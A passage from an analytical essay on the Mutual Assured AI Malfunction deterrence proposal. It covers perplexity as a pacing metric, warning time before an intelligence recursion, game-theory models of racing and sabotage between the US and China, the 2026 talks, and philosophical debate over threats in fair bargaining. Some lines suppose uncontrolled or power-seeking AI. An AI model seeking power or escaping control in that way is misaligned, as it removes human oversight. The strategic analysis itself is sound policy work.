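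Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. If companies limited only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

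Each company also measures loss on its own private computer code, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot compare their figures directly. A company that chose its own test could also choose one that made its models look weaker. A common test would solve this, but not the problem with reinforcement learning.

Perplexity would be even less useful to a trailing state than to another company. A foreign government can't measure it by satellite and would need the model itself or an inspector with access to it. A limit on perplexity would also not prevent a recursion, because a developer could stop improving its pretrained models and use thousands of copies of its current one to do AI research.

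A perplexity score could still be useful in an agreement that already had inspectors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone. Much of the acceleration in AI comes from using chips more efficiently, which raises capability without adding chips that a rival could count. Perplexity would reflect that gain if it came in pretraining, so using it would partly address Arnold's point about DeepSeek.

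### How much warning there would be

Abecassis objects that drawing the red line at recursion leaves almost no margin for error. If automated AI research could produce a decisive advantage in days or weeks, a rival would not have time to notice and respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to intervene. But they also warn in the same essay that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage shortly after starting machine-speed research. Their argument requires the process to be fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for rivals to stop it. Delaney thinks a middle speed is likely. If the process were much faster, it could take China by surprise, and if it were much slower, the United States might never get far enough ahead to dominate China.

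Months may not be long enough either. If a trailing state took three months to detect a recursion and act, the leader could by then have made progress that would previously have taken years. If the leader's new AI can find and repair weaknesses in the leader's networks, the cyberattacks the trailing state prepared beforehand may no longer work.

Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that states could use inspections to agree on earlier red lines with wider margins. But MAIM would then depend on inspections, which it was supposed to help bring about.

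### Why a state might race anyway

Even sabotage that works may not deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops the programme itself or a rival destroys it. If so, the state might as well keep going and hope the attack fails.

Suppose winning the race is worth 1,000 to the leader, and a sabotaged project wastes 100. If stopping is worth nothing, the leader should race unless the chance that sabotage works is above 1,000/1,100, or 91%. Few covert operations are that reliable. But if the leader would get an agreement worth 300 by stopping, the threshold falls to 64%. Offering the leader something in return for restraint can therefore deter it as much as making sabotage far more reliable.

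The objection also overstates how much a developer would lose by stopping. A developer that gave up only the recursion would keep its data centres, staff and customers, whereas an open attack could destroy much of that. The objection is much stronger against covert sabotage, because a state whose training run fails can restart from a saved copy and may lose only some time and money.

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. Abecassis admits this is a small sample, and games depend heavily on the assumptions of whoever designs them.

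Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will suffer even if the plan succeeds. The lower rungs of the ladder rely on denial. If denial is only partly effective, the trailing state has to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI warns that punishment is far more likely than denial to lead to a wider war.

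Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat could steer that state away from the riskiest methods, and the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, its rivals would also have good evidence that its intentions were hostile.

The first two points are reasonable, but they describe slowing a race, not deterring one. The third is weaker, because states have other reasons to protect data centres. The UAE is considering underground sites because Iran attacked data centres there, and nobody sees this as a bid for world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that rivals could then consider "sober next steps". They don't specify these, but the next steps on their ladder are physical attack and broader hostilities, which is the escalation MIRI predicted.

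### Whether the leader could deter the sabotage

The leading state can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than a nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

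Hendrycks and Khoja do not really answer this. They say that norms will change and that states will come to see sabotaging a bid for dominance as self-defence. But the leading state's government would have to share that view, and it is the least likely to. Their example of a successful ambiguous red line, the American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, weakens their case. If that threat has kept rivals from attacking the power grid, it might also keep them from attacking data centres and the power stations that supply them.

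The trailing state's best hope is that it has more to lose than the leader by giving way. In the AI example, when a disaster would leave each side with a payoff of −500, a trailing state that faces total defeat accepts up to a 6% risk of disaster, while the leader accepts only 1.7%. The trailing state loses this advantage if it is not convinced that it faces total defeat. Chinese leaders who expected to stay a few months behind, or to steal the leader's models, would have little reason to risk a war over a training run.

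Threats on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are easier to believe. States already spy on each other and carry out cyberattacks without going to war, so a trailing state could credibly threaten to do more of both. But a determined leading state could withstand these attacks most easily. Attacks higher on the ladder can do more damage to the leading state's project, but they also give it more reason to retaliate.

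Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could exploit this by threatening massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, fortifying those projects and hiding their progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. The strategy would undo most of the precautions that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and a trailing state that saw it coming would have a reason to attack before the defences were finished.

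Mazarr suggests that the United States and China instead formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting their own well enough that neither has to rely on the promise. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, so that neither country faces a single moment when it must attack or submit. But if recursive self-improvement did produce a sudden lead, good defences would protect the leader's project too, and the trailing state would have given up its best chance of stopping that project.

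## Whether mutual sabotage would keep power divided

If the threat of sabotage deters both the United States and China from starting an intelligence recursion for some years, each would have a veto over the other's most dangerous AI projects. That may keep either from dominating the other, but it doesn't settle how they divide what AI produces, and most countries would have no veto.

### Who has a veto

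Few states could stop a frontier AI project in the United States. China probably could, using hackers, agents inside AI companies or, at worst, missiles. Russia also has hackers and missiles, and it has almost no frontier AI to lose if the United States retaliates in kind. Iran damaged American-owned data centres in the Gulf, but most of the largest ones are out of its reach.

Suppose a project worth 100 can go ahead only if the leader and every state with a veto agree, and nobody gets anything otherwise. If they split the gain equally, a leader facing one veto keeps 50 and a leader facing four keeps 20. A state without a veto gets nothing, because nobody needs its consent. More vetoes spread the gains more widely, but they also raise the chance that someone blocks a harmless project. If each holder mistakenly does so in 5% of years, independently of the others, at least one of four holders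 will do so in about 19% of years.

Real vetoes are weaker than this. In the AI example, the trailing state gets 32.5 from its power to spoil, because the leader still does fairly well if talks fail.

MAIM also limits only part of what makes a state powerful. It targets recursive self-improvement, so the leader could go on selling AI services, building robots and growing its economy. In Sytsma's model, the leader can pull away without any self-improving AI. The standoff could therefore work as planned while the trailing state fell further behind. To prevent that, the trailing state would have to threaten ordinary data centres and factories, and the leader would be much more likely to treat that threat as a reason for war.

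Countries without a veto would benefit if the standoff made the great powers more careful. But they would have no say in when it ended, and some might be hit by the attacks, as the UAE and Bahrain were in 2026. To get a share of power, they would need other leverage, such as the Dutch monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, or two great powers competing for their support.

### When racing looks rational

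Whether the standoff lasts depends on how much each state wants to race. Many models start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon built such a model for RAND. In it, two states decide whether to speed up work on AGI, weighing the advantage of being first against dangers such as an uncontrolled AI or a war between great powers. If the expected harm from an uncontrolled AI outweighs the advantage of being first, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. This result depends on the states choosing before the race begins, when both can still hold back.

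Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make sabotage itself rare. But in the simplest version of the model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China both choose sabotage. They would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging, whatever its rival does. Power might stay divided in such a world, but only because each state kept damaging the other's work.

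Root then adds AI-designed "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to the model, and each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other later. Cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

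### When waiting offers no protection

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts later, when the race is already under way. Suppose deploying AGI costs a state 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and an unsafe one would do 500 in damage to each state. If its rival deploys, a state faces a 20% risk of losing 500 whether it deploys or waits, so that risk doesn't affect its decision. If second place is worth nothing, the state should deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, because an 80% chance of winning 12.5 is worth 10, the cost of deploying.

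With no rival, the state would wait until the prize was worth 137.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects a loss from doing so. If the damage from a catastrophe rises from 500 to 5,000, this region widens but the lower threshold stays at 12.5. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that holds its fire can expect to avoid the war, so the prospect of a worse war gives it more reason to wait.

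Tan's model does not include sabotage, but it is easy to add. If each state has the same chance of stopping the other's deployment, the catastrophe still cancels out, because both states run the same risk whichever of them deploys. But a state that tries to deploy may now waste its 10, so it needs a larger prize to make deployment worth attempting.

| Situation | Smallest prize worth deploying for |
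|---|---|
| Rival deploys if the state waits | 12.5 |
| Same, but sabotage works half the time | 25 |
| Same, without sabotage, but second place gets 32.5% of the prize | 36 |
| Same as the first row, but sabotage works 90% of the time | 125 |
| No rival | 137.5 |
| No rival, and the state counts the other's losses too | 262.5 |

Sabotage would have to work about 91% of the time to make a state as cautious as it would be without a rival.

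Tan prefers sharing the prize. In this example, the state in second place would have to receive almost 48% of it to raise the threshold to 262.5. The 32.5% that a trailing state gets by being able to spoil would help, but it falls far short. Tan also suggests that a state should put up a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 1,000, twice each state's loss from the catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much against a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller deposit would still do some good.

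Inspections have mixed effects in this model. Early on, they can reassure a leader that its rival is years away from AGI, so the leader spends more time on safety. Near the end, they may show a laggard that it is about to lose, which may lead it to rush out an unsafe AGI. If the laggard is able to sabotage the leader, it could do so instead, which would be less dangerous but could start a war.

A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has another reason to deploy first. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 50, five times the cost of deployment. It should then deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. This conclusion assumes, as all of Tan's results do, that somebody will deploy anyway, so a state that thinks its rival might hold back should not act on it.

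### When a pause serves both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. In their model, each of two states either races to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe. What they do depends mainly on how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. Their formulas give these results when the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible:

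| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of a safe win | Evenly matched states | Leader with a 90% chance of winning if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause if they trust each other | Leader pauses, trailing state races |
| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The trailing state is harder to persuade to pause. The leader will probably win anyway, so it gains little by cutting corners, while the trailing state may see haste as its only chance. When only the trailing state races, the leader has the most use for the threat of sabotage. Both states are more willing to pause if second place is worth more.

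In the model, however, a "pause" removes all risk of catastrophe, but one of the two states still ends up with superintelligence. A leader with a 90% chance of winning keeps that chance if both pause. Such an agreement would not keep power divided, so a trailing state that mainly feared American dominance would have little reason to sign it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take loss of control seriously. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Public worry is weak evidence of how a government would weigh loss of control against losing to a rival, and the model depends on that comparison. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part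 I)*, also hold that restraint by both countries is the rational choice for each.

### A qualified case for deterrence

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI* and give deterrence cautious support. After arguing that victory may not bring dominance, they put one state's payoffs roughly like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
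| State races | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with these payoffs, a state never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better if its rival races, so a nervous government would still race. Their case depends on each state being able to change what its rival does, and a threat of sabotage could help with that. If the threat cut the payoff from racing against a restrained rival from 3 to 2, each state would do better to hold back as long as the other did.

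Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could buy time for safety research and for societies to adapt. They also warn that it could escalate to nuclear war, although a race could too, and they can't say which is more likely to. Deterrence might also lead states to build AI systems designed to overpower a rival, and such systems may be more inclined to seek power for themselves. But states might train their AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much deterrence would add to this danger.

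States would consider deterrence most seriously if they had strong evidence that a catastrophe was close or that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But a state can't get into a rival's data centres at short notice. It would have to prepare years earlier, on weaker evidence, and its preparations might convince the rival that a race had begun.

### What could end the standoff

Even a standoff that works may not last long, because training AI will probably require less hardware over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and chips will eventually allow developers to go beyond today's frontier without giant data centres. If the computing power needed to train a given system fell by two-thirds every year, a training run that fills 81 buildings today would fit into one after four years, and a rival would struggle to find it.

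Spreading a project across several sites has a similar effect. If a saboteur has a 90% chance of disabling each site, and the project can carry on from any site that survives, the saboteur has only a 59% chance of stopping a project with five sites. That is below the 64% chance needed, in the earlier example, to deter a leader who has been offered good terms for stopping. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

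Better security would take away the safest kinds of sabotage first. Covert sabotage and cyberattacks might stop working while missile strikes could still succeed. The trailing state could then still block its rival's project, but only by risking a nuclear war. Hiding the project would make this worse, because the trailing state might fire at the wrong data centre.

The two sides are also unequally vulnerable. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power, the trailing state has 10, and each destroys 5 of the other's. The leader's advantage rises from 10 to 1 to 19 to 1. To keep the ratio the same, the trailing state would have to destroy ten times as much as it lost. Export controls would also make it hard for China to replace its chips. A trailing state can therefore fall further behind in an exchange of sabotage even if it does as much damage as it suffers, and a leader that knows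 this may be willing to provoke one.

A third state, such as Russia, might want the United States and China to cripple each other's projects because it could gain from the damage. If it secretly sabotaged an American training run, Washington might blame Beijing. Any state outside the standoff might also misunderstand or reject the rules, and MAIM works only if everyone able to start a dangerous project believes the threat.

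Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will end in a slow recursion, with AI improving AI under joint supervision. States would have to agree to this while sabotage was still a credible threat, since a leader with many small, well-protected sites would have little reason to accept supervision. The trailing state therefore has limited time to bargain. The joint project could also revive the commitment problem, because whoever ended up controlling its AI might no longer need the others' consent.

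### Restraint and resilience instead

The mutual promise not to attack AI projects is only one part of Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States would also watch China's progress closely, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and make its society harder to damage. Mazarr expects the main dangers to be separate shocks, such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on infrastructure, and thinks another great power would cause few of the deliberate ones. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would do little to protect against these shocks.

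Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy also relies on resilience, but it aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. The United States would also prepare to counter new weapons that AI gave its rivals, and keep its long-term options open. The three approaches offer a trailing state different things:

| Approach | AI projects | Pace of AI | What would protect a trailing state |
|---|---|---|---|
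| MAIM | Exposed to attack | No recursion until rivals accept it | Its power to stop the leader |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Protected, with promises not to attack | Continues | The leader's promises and its own resilience |
| AGI Rideout | Protected | Continues | Its own resilience |

Protecting AI projects may make a sudden war less likely, but two of Mazarr's remedies, staying near the frontier and making society resilient, are much easier for the leader than for a state short of chips. A trailing state could follow the same advice and still fall behind, with no way to block the leader's AI projects. Resilience would keep power divided only if AI progress were as gradual and uneven as Mazarr expects, or if the trailing state's nuclear deterrent survived.

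Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash also rate the risk lower than Hendrycks and colleagues do. In their framework, a preventive attack makes sense only if a government expects to lose a great deal of power, thinks the attack would delay its rival for long enough, and believes it could survive the response. American AI projects are hard to delay for long, and the United States has nuclear weapons, so a Chinese government would have good reason to doubt the last two. If it doubts them enough, sabotage is less likely to start a war, but China's veto is also weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues assume.

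### What the 2026 talks settled

Before Xi visited the White House in September 2026, American officials proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that Bessent described the aim as more openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". The White House then announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November. It also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China said that the countries could continue their dialogue and that AI had to stay under human control.

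Lonergan points out that these measures have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them. They are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Such a channel could still be useful in a standoff where each side can sabotage the other. If an American training run failed for unknown reasons, Washington could ask Beijing whether it was responsible before retaliating, although it might not believe the answer.

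Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). A recursion could also run for months in a company's data centre without involving a military decision.

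Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Those disputes matter more to the division of power than the incident channel does, because they affect how far behind China stays.

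A working channel for such talks could be the start of an agreement if both governments already prefer a mutual pause and merely distrust each other, as in some of Roussel and colleagues' cases. But if each expects the other to deploy regardless, as in Tan's model, talking changes little unless the leader also offers the trailing state a large share of the prize. None of the commitments announced in September or November included such an offer.

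## Whether leverage from threats should count in a fair division

If the leader offered a trailing state a large share of what AI produces, fear of sabotage or war might be part of the reason. Such an offer could keep the peace and still be unfair. Philosophers have argued about this kind of bargain since the 1950s, when one of them tried to settle a quarrel between two musicians.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

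Richard Braithwaite described the quarrel in a Cambridge lecture in December 1954, published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in adjoining flats, and each would like to play in the evenings without hearing the other. The numbers below show how much each man values an evening when both play, only Luke plays, only Matthew plays, or neither plays. They come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), rescaled to the common unit Braithwaite used to compare the two men's satisfaction.

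| Who plays | Luke | Matthew | Matthew's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Only Luke | 30 | 8 | −22 |
| Only Matthew | 15 | 36 | 21 |
| Both | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both men would do better by taking turns than by playing at once. To divide the evenings, Braithwaite first worked out what each man could threaten. Whatever the other does, Matthew increases his lead by playing and Luke reduces it by playing. So both threaten to play, which would leave Matthew 4 ahead. Braithwaite then chose the division of solo evenings that preserves this lead, which gives Matthew 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke 17. Each is about 21 better off than if both played every night.

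Matthew gets more evenings because a night of noise is less bad for him than for Luke. This is his threat advantage.

The figures depend on the common unit. Braithwaite assumed that each man gains equally by switching from his safest strategy to the one that most limits the other, while the other plays safe. Suppes (1958), in a *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired the attempt but doubted that the neighbours would accept an assumption supported mainly by geometry. If each man's best evening instead counts as 1 and his worst as 0, the same method gives Luke only about 13 evenings in 43.

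John Rawls rejected Braithwaite's approach, first in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness* (1958) and later in *A Theory of Justice* (1999). He changed the instruments to make the problem obvious. Suppose Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who needs quiet. On Braithwaite's analysis, it is then fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes. Luke gets no quiet evenings because he is more sensitive to noise, though that sensitivity might seem a reason to give him more of them.

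Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Dividing by threat advantage can settle rival claims, as trial by combat can, but people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling them by force and cunning. A fair bargain therefore needs a morally acceptable starting point. In Rawls's theory, people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it, so nobody has anything to bargain with. He did not object to game theory as an account of how amoral egoists might behave.

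Rawls asserted this conclusion more than he argued for it, and people often accept threats as part of fair bargaining. Few people would call a pay rise unfair because workers won it by threatening to strike. A defender of Rawls could answer that strikers only withhold their own work, while the drummer ruins somebody else's evening. David Gauthier built a theory of fair bargaining on a similar distinction.

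### Three views of where bargaining should start

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people, but excludes gains from coercion before the bargaining starts. His proviso forbids people to improve their own position by making others worse off, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Others are made worse off if they would have fared better in the person's absence. The baker from the earlier example may therefore take the ovens away, because the landlord would never have had them without the baker, but may not smash the landlord's windows.

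Gauthier defends the proviso with a story about masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides would gain, since the masters would save the cost of whips and guards. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving, because they agreed only to escape the coercion. Gauthier infers that rational people will not willingly keep a bargain whose terms depend on earlier coercion.

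This is a good argument when the coercion ends, but it is much weaker if the masters keep the means to resume it. A leading state that could still crush the trailing state ten years later would not need willing compliance, so it would have no selfish reason to give up the gains from its threats. Gauthier wanted to derive morality from self-interest alone, and here self-interest does not seem to be enough.

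In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan imagined people without government who divide their effort between producing goods, stealing them and guarding them. In time they reach a "natural distribution", in which nobody gains by fighting harder. They can then all benefit by agreeing to disarm, but nobody will accept less than they could hold by force. Buchanan thought an agreement that ignored this would not last, and that people would want to renegotiate when their relative strength changed.

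Buchanan accepted that the weak might agree to work for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence, which is close to slavery. His theory explains why such a contract could be stable, but not why the weak should regard it as fair. Under his theory, a state can also improve its claim simply by arming.

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry named the two sides of the underlying disagreement. Justice as mutual advantage holds that just terms are those that self-interested parties would accept given their actual bargaining power. Justice as impartiality, which Barry preferred, holds that just terms are those that people could defend to everyone affected without appealing to their own power.

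Barry objects to mutual advantage mainly because it gives nothing to anyone who can neither help nor harm the others, such as future generations. Rawls traces this way of thinking to ancient Greece and cites the debate at Melos in Thucydides. Athenian envoys told the people of that small island that justice was a matter for parties of equal power. The Melians refused to surrender, and Athens killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

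Impartiality protects weak states in principle, but it gives a dominant state no selfish reason to comply, and impartial people may disagree about the right division. For example, China has about four times as many people as the United States, so equal shares per person would give it roughly 80% of whatever the two countries divide. Dividing by contribution to AI would give it far less.

Game theory gives some reason to think that fair norms can develop without anyone aiming at fairness. The philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated a population whose members meet in pairs and demand a third, a half or two-thirds of a good, and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 200 runs of the simulation from random starting points, most of which ended with everyone demanding half. People who demand two-thirds succeed only when they meet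 someone who demands a third. But everyone in the simulation has the same power, so it gives a state that has fallen far behind little reason to expect a fair share.

### What each starting point gives the trailing state

In the AI example, where the leader can threaten to suppress and the trailing state can threaten to spoil, the split depends on whose threats count:

| Whose threats count | Payoffs if talks fail (leader, trailing state) | Leader's share | Trailing state's share |
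|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 60, 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Only the leader's | 55, 0 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Both sides' | 25, −10 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Only the trailing state's | 20, 2 | 59 | 41 |

Braithwaite's method gives the trailing state 32.5. If suppressing and spoiling both break Gauthier's proviso, the trailing state gets 25. Buchanan's answer depends on which threats the parties could carry out. If neither side can commit to its threat, the trailing state again gets 25. If only the leader's threat is believable, it gets 22.5.

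A leader might offer 22.5 on the grounds that it refuses to reward blackmail. That offer counts the leader's threat but ignores the trailing state's, so the principle is less neutral than it sounds. A leader that ignored threats on both sides would offer 25.

The same problem can arise with promises that look even-handed. Mazarr's proposed mutual promise not to attack AI projects would remove the trailing state's threat, but it might leave the leader free to cut off trade and chips. Mazarr also wants the United States to show restraint with its new AI capabilities, so that it does not appear to want to subjugate anyone. This restraint would improve the trailing state's terms only if it extended to economic pressure.

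It is not always clear what counts as a threat, though. Under Gauthier's test, a leader that stops selling its own chips does not wrong the trailing state, because that state would not have had those chips if the leader had never existed. If suppression means only this, even Gauthier might accept 22.5. Pressing other countries to stop selling is harder to defend. Likewise, under the test China may withhold its own rare earths but normally may not sabotage a data centre.

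Excluding every threat would still leave the leader with 75, three-quarters of the total, because its lead in AI means it would do far better than the trailing state if talks failed peacefully. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls rules out threats, wealth, political power and natural talent as bases for political justice. By that standard all four divisions are suspect. But Rawls was writing about the institutions of a single society, and he did not think the same principles of distribution applied between countries.

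### Self-defence and extraction

Rehman and two colleagues at RAND called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that a rival threatening to sabotage its project is trying to preserve some balance of power.

A threat can be both coercion and self-defence, as when a householder threatens a burglar. It is more useful to ask what the threatener wants, and whether it would carry out the threat against someone who left it alone, than to decide which description fits.

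In the AI example, the power to spoil raises the trailing state's share from 22.5 to 32.5. Of that gain of 10, 2.5 comes from defending itself and 7.5 from extracting a larger share. Suppose the trailing state commits to spoil only if the leader suppresses it. If talks fail, the leader would then be 50 ahead by coexisting but only 35 ahead by suppressing, so it chooses to coexist, and the trailing state gets 25. To reach 32.5, the trailing state has to threaten to spoil even if the leader does nothing to it.

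The line is harder to draw for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction because the danger lies in the future. A trailing state might reasonably fear that a recursion would end in its conquest or in an AI that nobody controls. But the leader could say it is racing in self-defence too, because it fears its rival will reach a recursion first. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Some lawyers extend this right to an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI model is not an attack of either kind.

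Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat will push reluctant states into cooperative arrangements, as well as provide protection. Using the threat to get an inspection that shows whether a recursion is under way is still close to self-defence, but using it to get a share of the leader's profits is much closer to extraction. Even then, a state may need a certain share to stay independent. Even without an attack, a trailing state that received almost nothing while the leader's economy grew a hundredfold might be at the leader's mercy within a few years.

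### Treaties obtained by force

International law excludes some threats from bargaining. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. In a 1973 fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland, the International Court of Justice accepted the principle but dismissed Iceland's complaint of pressure because it was vague and unsupported by evidence.

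At the conference that drafted the convention, 19 developing countries proposed that the article also cover economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would make too many treaties uncertain. The conference settled for a separate declaration that condemns such pressure but does not void treaties obtained through it.

This compromise suits a leader in AI. An agreement the leader won by cutting off chips would normally be valid, while one the trailing state won by threatening to bomb data centres would probably be void, unless the threat was lawful self-defence. Lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force. In the example, applying the article would move the division towards 22.5.

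Article 52 could also make the trailing state's gains less durable. A leader that agreed to share its AI wealth under threat of attack could wait until the threat was no longer credible, then argue that the treaty had never been valid. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, though it regards many of the convention's rules as binding customary law.

### Whether to pay a state that can do damage

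A government may have to deal with leverage even if it thinks leverage should not count. In the earlier calculation, the leader does better by conceding if it thinks the trailing state is more than 19% likely to spoil. Refusing on principle could leave the leader with 25 instead of 67.5, and the damage would also hurt people who had no part in the decision.

In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), Stephen John Stedman studies a similar problem in civil wars. He calls leaders and factions "spoilers" if they use violence to undermine a peace they think threatens their interests, and he distinguishes them by their aims. Limited spoilers want something specific, such as safety or recognition, and concessions may satisfy them. Greedy spoilers want more whenever they have less to lose by demanding it, so concessions can encourage them. Total spoilers want complete power and will not honour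 a compromise.

Concessions can help keep the peace. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO received international money to turn itself into a political party, and it kept the peace after losing the 1994 election. But concessions can also fail, as they did in Cambodia. After the ruling party lost the 1993 election, some of its leaders threatened to break away with several eastern provinces. The party got an almost equal share of power, with its leader, Hun Sen, as one of two prime ministers. In 1997 Hun Sen overthrew the other prime minister.

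A leader in AI would have to guess which kind of spoiler it faced. A trailing state that only wanted to remain independent would be a limited spoiler, and meeting its demand might settle the dispute. But a concession to a greedy state could invite further demands, and other countries would see that the power to do damage wins concessions. Anbarci and colleagues found that the rule for dividing the gains affects how much the parties spend on arms before they negotiate.

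The AI example suggests a middle course, in which the leader offers 25 before anyone makes a threat, whether or not the trailing state could carry out sabotage. The leader would get 2.5 less than it would by exploiting a defenceless rival. The trailing state would have no complaint about the leader's threats, and it would gain nothing by building the means of sabotage if the leader kept to that offer. But it would still have a reason to build them if it thought the leader would withdraw the offer once dominant.

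### Threats in dividing the long-term future

The stakes could be much larger if people use superintelligence to settle space and bargain over its resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers how groups with different values might divide them. Trade could give many groups nearly everything they want, because they often want different things. For example, a group that cared about beautiful star systems could trade with one that wanted planets to live on.

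Threats could ruin this. In one of the essay's examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Her indifference gives her the advantage, as it does for Rawls's drummer. Bob may think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives her the resources.

Even rare threats could do great harm if somebody carried them out. *Convergence and Compromise* supposes that 1% of all resources go into making the worst possible things. If good and bad count equally, this lowers the value of the future only from 100 to 98. If bad things weigh 100 times as much as good ones, the 99% spent on good things is worth 99 and the 1% spent on bad things is worth −100, so the future has a total value of −1, which is worse than nothing. Groups with better values may also be less willing to make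 threats, and could lose most of their resources to groups that are willing.

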